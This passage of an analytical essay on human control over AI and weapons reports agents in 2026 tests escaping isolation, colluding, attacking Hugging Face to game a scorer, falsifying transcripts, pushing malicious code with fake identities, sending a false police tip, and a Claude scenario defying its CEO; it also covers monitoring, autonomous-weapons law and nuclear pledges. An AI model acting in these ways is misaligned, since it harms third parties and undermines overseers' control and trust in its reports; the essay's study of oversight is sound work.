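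Part of the gap between the two studies is arithmetic. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 47%.

The remaining difference must have other causes, such as an opponent who keeps escalating or the pressure to win. The rate per game is more relevant for a country that consults a model throughout a long crisis.

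Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An adviser who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be the opposite. Gemini was the most consistent model in crises and also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency isn't a sign of caution. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The gap may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

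*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Researchers who use games to test models may therefore be removing some of the restraint they want to measure. Some models also recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, with nothing else changed, and governments should not rely on restraint that varies with language.

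None of these studies tests whether a model would doubt a false warning, as Stanislav Petrov did. Payne's simulated accidents come closest, because a player saw the rival's move without knowing whether the rival had intended it. A better test would give models and serving officers the same ambiguous warnings, some real and some false, and count how often each group believed a false warning or dismissed a real one.

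### Can an agent refuse?

Anthropic has tested whether Claude would defy someone in authority. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a scenario in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude warned the company's leadership, and a simulated chief executive rejected the warning and told Claude to stop. Claude repeated its warnings and helped an employee blow the whistle.

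Claude's refusal looks like the kind that could disappear if machines replaced soldiers, but the researchers had built the scenario so that Claude was right. If the chief executive had had good reasons, the same conduct would have meant that Claude overruled its supervisor because of a mistaken belief. Anthropic has also published simulated cases in which agents altered records or hid a change to computer code. Developers who want a model to resist bad orders have to avoid teaching it to resist good ones, and they can't tell whether they have succeeded from a test in which resisting is the only right answer.

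### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents without the usual safeguards to test how well its models could attack software. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models.

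Many of these agents had tasks that the test's writers had unintentionally made impossible. The agents looked for a way to trick the program that scored them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of METR's report posted on an online forum, one agent judged the activity malicious and declined to take part.

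OpenAI's own technical report shows that the company had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which OpenAI traced to the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had brought down a shared system, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the system offline and fixed several weaknesses. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that agents were communicating, and testing resumed on 7 July.

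The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after another internal alert. It then stopped the tests and, within five days, halted all work on the experimental model behind most of the attack.

The decision on 27 June resembles the telephone call at Minot, when someone raised the right doubt and a colleague settled it too quickly. The staff on call had an alert, access to the evidence and the authority to act. But they were judging one unusual test run, and other people had the earlier observations that would have made it look more serious. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and has promised a more centralised process for handling incidents, tighter network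 controls and closer monitoring of the models' written reasoning.

METR's account has its own limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had far too much material to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. A reader on the forum argued that investigators should have the access and editorial independence of those who examine American transport accidents. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

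### A British test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident later that month. It gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and left their internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs, or about 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar in 1 of 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of 44. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

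That person refused to accept the code. A member of the public was also suspicious of it and opened it only in a secure environment. AISI's security team noticed nothing until 28 July, three days after the activity began, when general monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

The maintainer was in the loop, since the project would not accept the code without a person's approval. The maintainer had time to review the code, could reject it, and didn't depend on the agent for information. AISI's staff could watch the agents and interrupt them, but nobody was watching as the agents acted. AISI concedes that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and "resting on human vigilance". It has since promised monitoring that can block actions during a test, stricter limits on internet access, and checks that each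 task has a legitimate solution.

In October AISI published a second investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, based on simulated repeats of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A supervisor who checks a model's intentions by questioning it could therefore get a correct answer and still be wrong about what the model will do. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. AISI (2026) considers the findings relevant outside testing because people increasingly let models carry out long tasks unsupervised.

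### The false police tip

On 18 July an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and one page had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but didn't mention submitting forms.

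The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The delay was 81 days, though news reports call it two months, and the police called it "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter had therefore prevented any harm long before anyone knew about the problem.

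Two days later, Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions, some on websites run by American government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases had minimal effect and were much less serious than its earlier security incidents. In most cases, Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make this less likely. It also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

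### Information and time fail first

People could stop the agents in all these cases once they understood what was happening, but working that out took much longer than the agents needed to act.

| Incident in 2026 | Who noticed | Time before the organisation running the agents understood |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 9 days from the start of the break-in |
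| AISI's cybersecurity test | AISI's security team | 3 days |
| False police tip | Anthropic | Up to 81 days |
| Unauthorised access by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | About 7 months |

Of the five conditions for a working check, *information* failed most clearly. The evidence was usually in a log that nobody was reading or with a team that didn't pass it on. The logs were also imperfect. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though each falsification was small. The agents did this because they wrongly believed the scoring program would read the transcripts.

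*Time* ran out because the agents worked faster than anyone could read. Within hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. Reading all 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each would take 583 hours, so five people reading day and night for all five days would barely have finished. They would also have had to read the transcripts, which were far longer.

Supervisors had enough *authority* to intervene, as AISI showed by stopping its runs in an hour. *Willingness* was lacking at least once, when OpenAI's staff let the June run continue. *Independence* helped most where outsiders were involved, because Hugging Face and the software maintainer did not share the testers' assumption that the agents were safely contained.

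### Limited harm and artificial tests

The harm was small in most of these incidents. AISI found no real-world damage, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The break-in at Hugging Face was more serious, because agents ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. The outcome also depended on the agents' goals. Agents trying to destroy data could presumably have done a good deal of damage in the week before OpenAI understood what was happening.

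The tests also differed from ordinary use. OpenAI and AISI had switched off safeguards to find out what the models could do, and some tasks were impossible or appeared to be. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and software used in its public product could reduce the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is strong evidence against applying the July rates to everyday chatbots. It is less reassuring about supervision, because both organisations were deliberately testing dangerous abilities and so had more reason than most users to watch closely.

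Newer models may behave better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but the two disagree about why newer models attacked less. One explanation is better training, and the other is that newer models more often recognise a test, in which case their good behaviour might not last outside it. Anthropic also reports substantial progress on its older simulations, in which models had resorted to blackmail. Only monitoring of real use can show whether that improvement lasts outside tests either.

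### Machines that watch machines

Agents do so much work that some automated monitoring is unavoidable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much such monitoring can add. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during a security test, and found three in which it had broken into outside systems. This search missed a group of transcripts, and staff discovered a fourth case, from January, only in August.

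Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, a person would need about 8 million hours, or 4,000 working years, to read all 481 million. The scan found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

Finding four known cases again is a useful test of the scan, but it doesn't show that the scan would detect an unfamiliar kind of misconduct. Claude was also reviewing other versions of Claude. If the reviewer accepts the same bad excuses as the model it reviews, it can miss the misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that the invalid justifications they observed could make monitoring harder. A reviewer from a different developer would probably be more independent, though the researchers saw similar behaviour in other companies' models.

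A search after the fact also comes too late to prevent anything. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a monitor that runs during a test and, when it detects an attempt to escape the test environment or unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI ran the automatic reviewer from its public products on records of the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, although OpenAI already knew which records to check.

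Because serious incidents are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise many false alarms for each real one. A monitor that wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 harmless transcripts would raise about 48,000 false alarms in a set of 481 million. Checking each for ten minutes would take four people a full year. Staff who saw so many false alarms would probably start to dismiss alarms, as the on-call team did with a real one in June.

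Blocking the action before alerting anyone reduces this danger, because a tired reviewer then decides whether to restart a test rather than whether to stop one. Developers can do this because interrupting a test, unlike interrupting an air defence, does little harm.

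## Laws and military rules: what human control is required to mean

Armed forces have written rules on human control, whereas AI companies could decide for themselves how closely to watch their agents. Governments have argued in Geneva since 2014 about what the military rules should require for autonomous weapons.

### Three wordings

Campaigners, many governments and the Red Cross ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The Red Cross repeated it in the title of a statement on 18 November 2026 (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026). No treaty defines the phrase, and its supporters don't insist on the exact words. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) treats it as equivalent to the wording then under discussion in Geneva. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*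 (2026) calls the idea more important than the term.

The Geneva wording comes from a group of government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Their draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" for these weapons to comply with international law. That mainly means humanitarian law, the law of war, which requires armies to tell fighters from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions. States "should" ensure this judgement and control through measures that include:

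- a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations
- limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks, so that users can anticipate the effects
- no significant change to the mission by the system itself without human intervention
- timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or disable itself
- a defined perimeter, with use only against military objects.

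US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment before launch and have no influence afterwards, whereas "control" suggests some power over the weapon after launch. In March 2026 the US delegation refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

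The experts' final report in September used another phrase, "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had urged states to attach "human" to both nouns. Greece accepted the new word order because the text made clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. In another transcript, Turkey says it understands that the words create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. So governments that accepted the same phrase already disagree about how much it requires.

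### One drone under each rule

Imagine a loitering drone that searches for mobile missile launchers and dives into one when it finds it. The three standards would treat its missions differently:

| Mission | "Meaningful human control", as most supporters read it | Geneva draft, December 2025 | US directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer studies the video for two minutes and approves the target | Allowed | Not covered | Allowed |
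| An officer approves each target in two seconds | Forbidden | Not covered | Depends on what is "appropriate" |
| The drone attacks alone, for 20 minutes, in a small area of empty desert, and the crew can call it off | Probably allowed | Allowed | Allowed after senior review |
| The drone attacks alone, for two and a half hours, over a region with villages, and nobody can recall it | Forbidden | Doubtful | Possible after senior review |

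The biggest gap in the December draft is that it covers only weapons that attack "without intervention by a human operator". A two-second click of approval is an intervention, so none of the draft's requirements for control would apply to a drone that needs one, however little the officer knew. A 2024 draft had closed this gap by including weapons that need only "nominal human input" after activation, and Article 36 supported including them.

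The September report partly closes this gap again. Before it was adopted, the group's chair explained that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", according to the United Nations transcript. A drone that could attack alone would therefore be covered even if an officer approved each target. The chair also distinguished a class of targets, such as any missile launcher, from a particular formation that officers had identified themselves. A drone sent to attack that formation might fall outside the definition. The cruise missiles that hit the school in Minab would also fall outside it, because people had set their coordinates.

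The draft's main obstacle to the long search over villages is its ban on using weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The drone might not need a recall button, since a self-destruct mechanism can take its place, but a drone that destroys itself after two and a half hours could still hit the wrong truck before then.

Under the American directive, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive also requires realistic testing and displays that trained operators can easily understand. The meaning of "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the mission. The Lieber Institute gives the example of a defensive counter-drone system, which may need less human input than a loitering munition in a city. This flexibility is sensible, but it leaves the drone's crew without a numerical limit on the area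 or length of a search.

The same article suggests that a rigid control requirement could keep operators in constant manual mode. This objection doesn't apply to the Geneva draft, which lets the drone attack alone within limits that people have set, but it would be a good one against a rule requiring manual control throughout.

### The directive and the new command

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive by about September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. A new version could change how the directive treats the drone. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

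The Pentagon is preparing to use many more such weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programmes under one headquarters. It should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating the command requires legislation, but according to an internal Pentagon memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

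The mission statement Vincent quotes is about building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. It doesn't mention human judgment, though nothing in it exempts the command from the directive. The risk is that a headquarters that has promised rapid results will also strongly influence what counts as an appropriate level of judgment.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define "meaningful human control" precisely, using two conditions. Under *tracking*, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Under *tracing*, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and know that others could rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

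They adapted these conditions from a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control an action if the process behind it would respond to reasons to act differently. Suppose the drone's commander wants to destroy launchers and spare civilians. If a bus full of children parks beside a launcher and the drone breaks off its attack, it is tracking the commander's reasons. If it dives anyway, tracking fails, even if an officer clicked "approve". Tracing fails if nobody who built or launched the drone understood that it confuses launchers with fuel tankers.

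This explains why an officer who approves every strike may have little control, and why a commander who is asleep during the attack may have some. But philosophers have found problems with both conditions. One problem is deciding whose reasons should count. A drone that kills civilians because its commander wants them dead is tracking the commander's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this by counting only relevant moral reasons. But then a drone that overrode its commander's order to kill civilians would be under "human control", even though nobody present could direct it.

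Tracing can be too easy to satisfy on paper. An army could train one officer, have them sign a form and blame them later, as happens to the operators in Elish's "moral crumple zones". Tracing may also be impossible to satisfy for weapons that learn. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does, so using one would be wrong. A common reply is that a commander who knowingly releases an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking that risk. This seems right if the commander knew the weapon was unpredictable, but less so if the manufacturer had assured everyone that it was reliable.

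Neither condition gives anyone the means to stop an attack, so they work better as a test of a weapon's design than as a complete rule. Engineers can at least measure tracking. For example, they can park a bus beside a dummy launcher a hundred times and count how often the drone breaks off its attack.

### Geneva, November 2026

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September, their chair later told a United Nations meeting. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report didn't reflect all the progress made but was enough to begin negotiating a treaty. A review conference of the CCW's 128 parties met from 16 November to decide whether to begin negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft treaty within a year. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by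 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees proposed concluding the talks by 2028, with 15 days of talks each year.

The CCW works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who writes for an advocacy group's newsletter, describes how the text weakened overnight. By about two in the morning, supporters had given up the promise of a treaty but still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

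The conference ended on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Jurist reports that experts will develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged a "glass half full or half empty" scenario, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

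A majority of states want binding rules. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported negotiating them or were open to it. These states argue that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. ThePrint reports a related worry about accountability, because humanitarian law places duties on states and people and cannot bind a machine that makes a mistake.

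The United States prefers voluntary norms. It argues that existing law already requires human judgment where it matters, that fixed standards would hold back its forces against enemies who ignore them, and that commanders remain accountable anyway. The argument about enemies is the most serious, because a state that cheats could act faster. But the same objection applies to most arms control, and limiting where a drone may search for targets slows it less than requiring a person to approve every shot.

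*Russia* also says that existing law is enough and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. In a 2024 comment to the UN, it called human control over AI weapons an important constraint. But it rejected both "meaningful human control" and the Geneva wording because international law doesn't clearly define them, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. International law does lack clear definitions, but states would settle them in the negotiations that Russia blocked.

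*China* has supported a ban in principle since 2018, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. The features it listed that year include a lack of human control throughout the whole process and the impossibility of switching the weapon off. The imagined drone would not be covered if it had an off switch, so China can endorse a ban while developing almost any weapon it is likely to want. Accounts of the November conference mostly blame Russia and the United States for the weak result.

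The majority could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as states did with landmines in 1997 after talks there had produced only partial limits. The 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines outright, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several European states have recently left it. States negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons might face the same choice between a strong text and the participation of the countries that build most of the weapons.

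### Nuclear pledges and the Perimeter system

On nuclear weapons, governments agree more readily, partly because their promises are vaguer. The wordings collected by the Arms Control Association cover different stages of a launch:

| Statement | What people must do |
|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States, August 2022 | Control all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons |
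| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Control "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| US law for the 2025 fiscal year | Take "positive human actions" to execute the president's decision |
| US report, May 2026 | Remain in the loop for informing and executing the president's decisions, "in all cases" |
| Russian report, 2026 | Play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |

The 2022 British, French and American statement is the broadest because it also covers the information that reaches a leader. If software alone classified a radar track as a missile and passed it to the president, that would arguably break the three countries' promise. The Biden–Xi statement would allow this as long as the president then made the decision. It would also allow fully automated launch centres, which the American statute seems to rule out, although Congress wrote only that the use of AI "should not compromise"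 the principle. China's November 2025 white paper calls for relevant weapons to be under human control but doesn't specify at which stage.

Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, shows how little a human in the loop can mean. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), the leadership would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the General Staff was lost, officers in Perimeter's bunker could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Designers had considered a version without the officers, but the Soviet Union didn't build it.

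Perimeter's officers were in the loop and could choose to do nothing. But they would have had nobody to ask, because loss of contact was one of the conditions for acting, and their main evidence would have come from the same sensors that had prompted the decision. Perimeter would probably satisfy Russia's 2026 statement. In 2011, the commander of Russia's strategic missile forces said the system still existed.

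Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, defended it as a way to give leaders more time. He argued, reasonably, that a leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that the country could still retaliate if the warning proved true. Perimeter might have made the leadership less likely to launch by mistake while leaving the last decision to people who could check almost nothing. The Soviet Union also kept it secret, so it did little to discourage an American attack.

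### What anyone could verify

States could not easily verify each other's promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) warn that such pledges can create a false sense of security, because people may trust a faulty system too much or distrust a sound one. They propose that states agree on a limit for the risk of an accidental launch, such as 1 in 10 million per year, and calculate whether their systems meet it, as regulators do for nuclear reactors.

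Suppose that one false warning a year enters the system. Automatic checks miss it 1 time in 100, operators miss it 1 time in 100, and leaders act on it 1 time in 1,000. The yearly risk is then

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 10 million,

which just meets the limit. But if the operators rely on the same data as the automatic checks and miss half of the warnings that those checks miss, the risk is 50 times higher. Saltini and Pan concede that the method handles human and organisational failures poorly, and that states may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. A clean record can't replace the calculation either. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the risk was below 1 in 10 million a year, a country would need about 30 million years without an accident.

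The calculation would still help a government find the weakest part of its own system. But it is a poor basis for trust between rivals, because each would have to accept the other's numbers without checking them or reveal how its own command system works.

For conventional weapons, some of the Geneva measures are easier to check than others. Wreckage and radar tracks can show where a drone flew and for how long, so outsiders could sometimes detect a breach of an agreed area or time limit. Outsiders cannot see whether an officer exercised judgment. An inspector might establish that a captured drone needs approval to attack, but a software update could remove that requirement from the rest of the fleet.

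The best evidence of human control would be a log of what the officer saw, when they saw it and when they approved the strike. The draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems requires states to investigate possible violations internally, but it does not require them to show anyone their logs. Turkey stated that nothing in the final report should require states to share source code or training data. Investigators could check a log without seeing either, but only if a government gave them access to it after an incident.

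### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also restrict how the military uses their technology. Anthropic's terms for military use of its model Claude ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Lieber Institute, the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, and in February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit.

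Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without people. The following summer, Claude and other models attacked real organisations during tests, which supports his judgement. A company that knows how its product fails has good reason to refuse a use that could kill civilians.

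The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law should determine how the military fights. A commander can't plan operations that depend on software the supplier might withdraw over a disputed clause, and a company could impose worse conditions than these. This is a strong argument against letting contractors supervise individual operations, but a weaker one against a limit that both sides know before signing, because the Pentagon can buy elsewhere.

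The Lieber Institute reports that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon refers to existing policy requirements for human control. This protects less than a ban would if the Pentagon can rewrite the policy, so it matters which version of the directive applies. OpenAI has said that its contract holds the Pentagon to the rules as they stood at signing.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate supply-chain designation. Both rulings were provisional, and neither settled whether a government may punish a supplier for insisting on such limits.

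### Could machines follow the law better than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines could in time obey the laws of war better than people do. A robot need not shoot first to save itself, so it can wait until it is sure of a target, and it has no anger or wish for revenge. It could also combine data from many sensors faster than a soldier, and record crimes by the soldiers beside it. Arkin cited an American military survey from Iraq in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to mistreating civilians. He did not claim that robots would be perfect.

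The record of people under fire supports this argument. Calley's men killed villagers who were plainly unarmed, and the frightened crew of the Vincennes reported that an aircraft was descending when their own displays showed it was not. Critics such as Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, replied that machines couldn't tell civilians from fighters. Machines have since become much better at recognising objects, so that objection is weaker for tanks and launchers. It remains serious where a person's status as a civilian or fighter depends on what they are doing and why. Judging whether civilian deaths would be excessive is harder still, because people disagree about the right answer, which leaves engineers little to test a machine against.

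Replacing soldiers with drones can lower the average number of unlawful killings but make the worst battles deadlier. Suppose that each of 1,000 soldiers independently has a 1% chance of killing a civilian unlawfully in a battle, which makes about ten such killings per battle. Now suppose that 1,000 drones replace them, and that the drones share a flaw that appears in one battle in 200 and makes every drone kill a civilian. The average falls to five per battle, but 1,000 civilians die whenever the flaw appears. Commanders could reduce this danger by using different software in different units or releasing only a few drones at once.

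Others object on principle. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that a decision to kill requires a person who can appreciate the value of the life at stake, however accurate a machine proves in tests. But I find it hard to see why a family should prefer a higher chance of being killed by a soldier to a lower chance of being killed by a machine. I think a more serious objection is that obedient machines could carry out an unlawful order that many soldiers would refuse.

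The advantages Arkin describes don't require removing the person, however. Software could be allowed to cancel a strike that an officer had approved, for example if a bus parks beside the launcher, but not to start one. The officer could still refuse to approve a strike. This arrangement would miss some valid targets, and it would suit planned strikes better than defending a ship against incoming missiles.

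### Which texts secure more than a person's presence

An officer needs information, time and authority to stop a bad strike, and the texts differ in how much of each they secure:

| Text | Information | Time | Authority to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Meaningful human control" | Implied, not specified | Implied, not specified | Implied, not specified |
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Tests, training, clear displays | Limits on the mission, none on the pace of decisions | Deactivation, or self-destruction instead |
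| US directive, 2023 | Tests, training, clear displays | No minimum | Procedures for switching functions off |
| Nuclear statement of 2022 | People involved in informing the decision | No minimum | Human control, not specified |
| Biden–Xi statement | Nothing | Nothing | A person decides |
| US nuclear law | Nothing | Nothing | A person must act to launch |

The Geneva draft does the most for human control, even though many of its measures are worded with "should". It also calls for measures against automation bias, which few other official texts mention. Human Rights Watch regrets that the draft no longer demands weapons whose effects are "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible, because that would have improved the information they get. The directive has comparable provisions on testing and displays but lets officials decide how much judgment is enough. The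 Biden–Xi statement and the American nuclear statute require little more than that a person be present and act.

None of these texts sets a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of targets per reviewer. An army could follow all the rules on training and displays and still give an analyst only 20 seconds to decide. The Lieber Institute article, which is fairly sympathetic to the American position, recommends minimum review protocols partly for this reason.

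The American objection that no single threshold suits every weapon is correct, but a treaty or directive could specify how to set one for each. Before fielding a system, an army would plant known errors among the system's proposals, measure how long officers need to catch most of them, and make that the minimum review time. The minimum would be very different for a counter-drone gun and a targeting cell. If officers couldn't catch most of the errors in the time a weapon allows, the army would have to limit where it used the weapon or admit that the officers' approval was not a safeguard.
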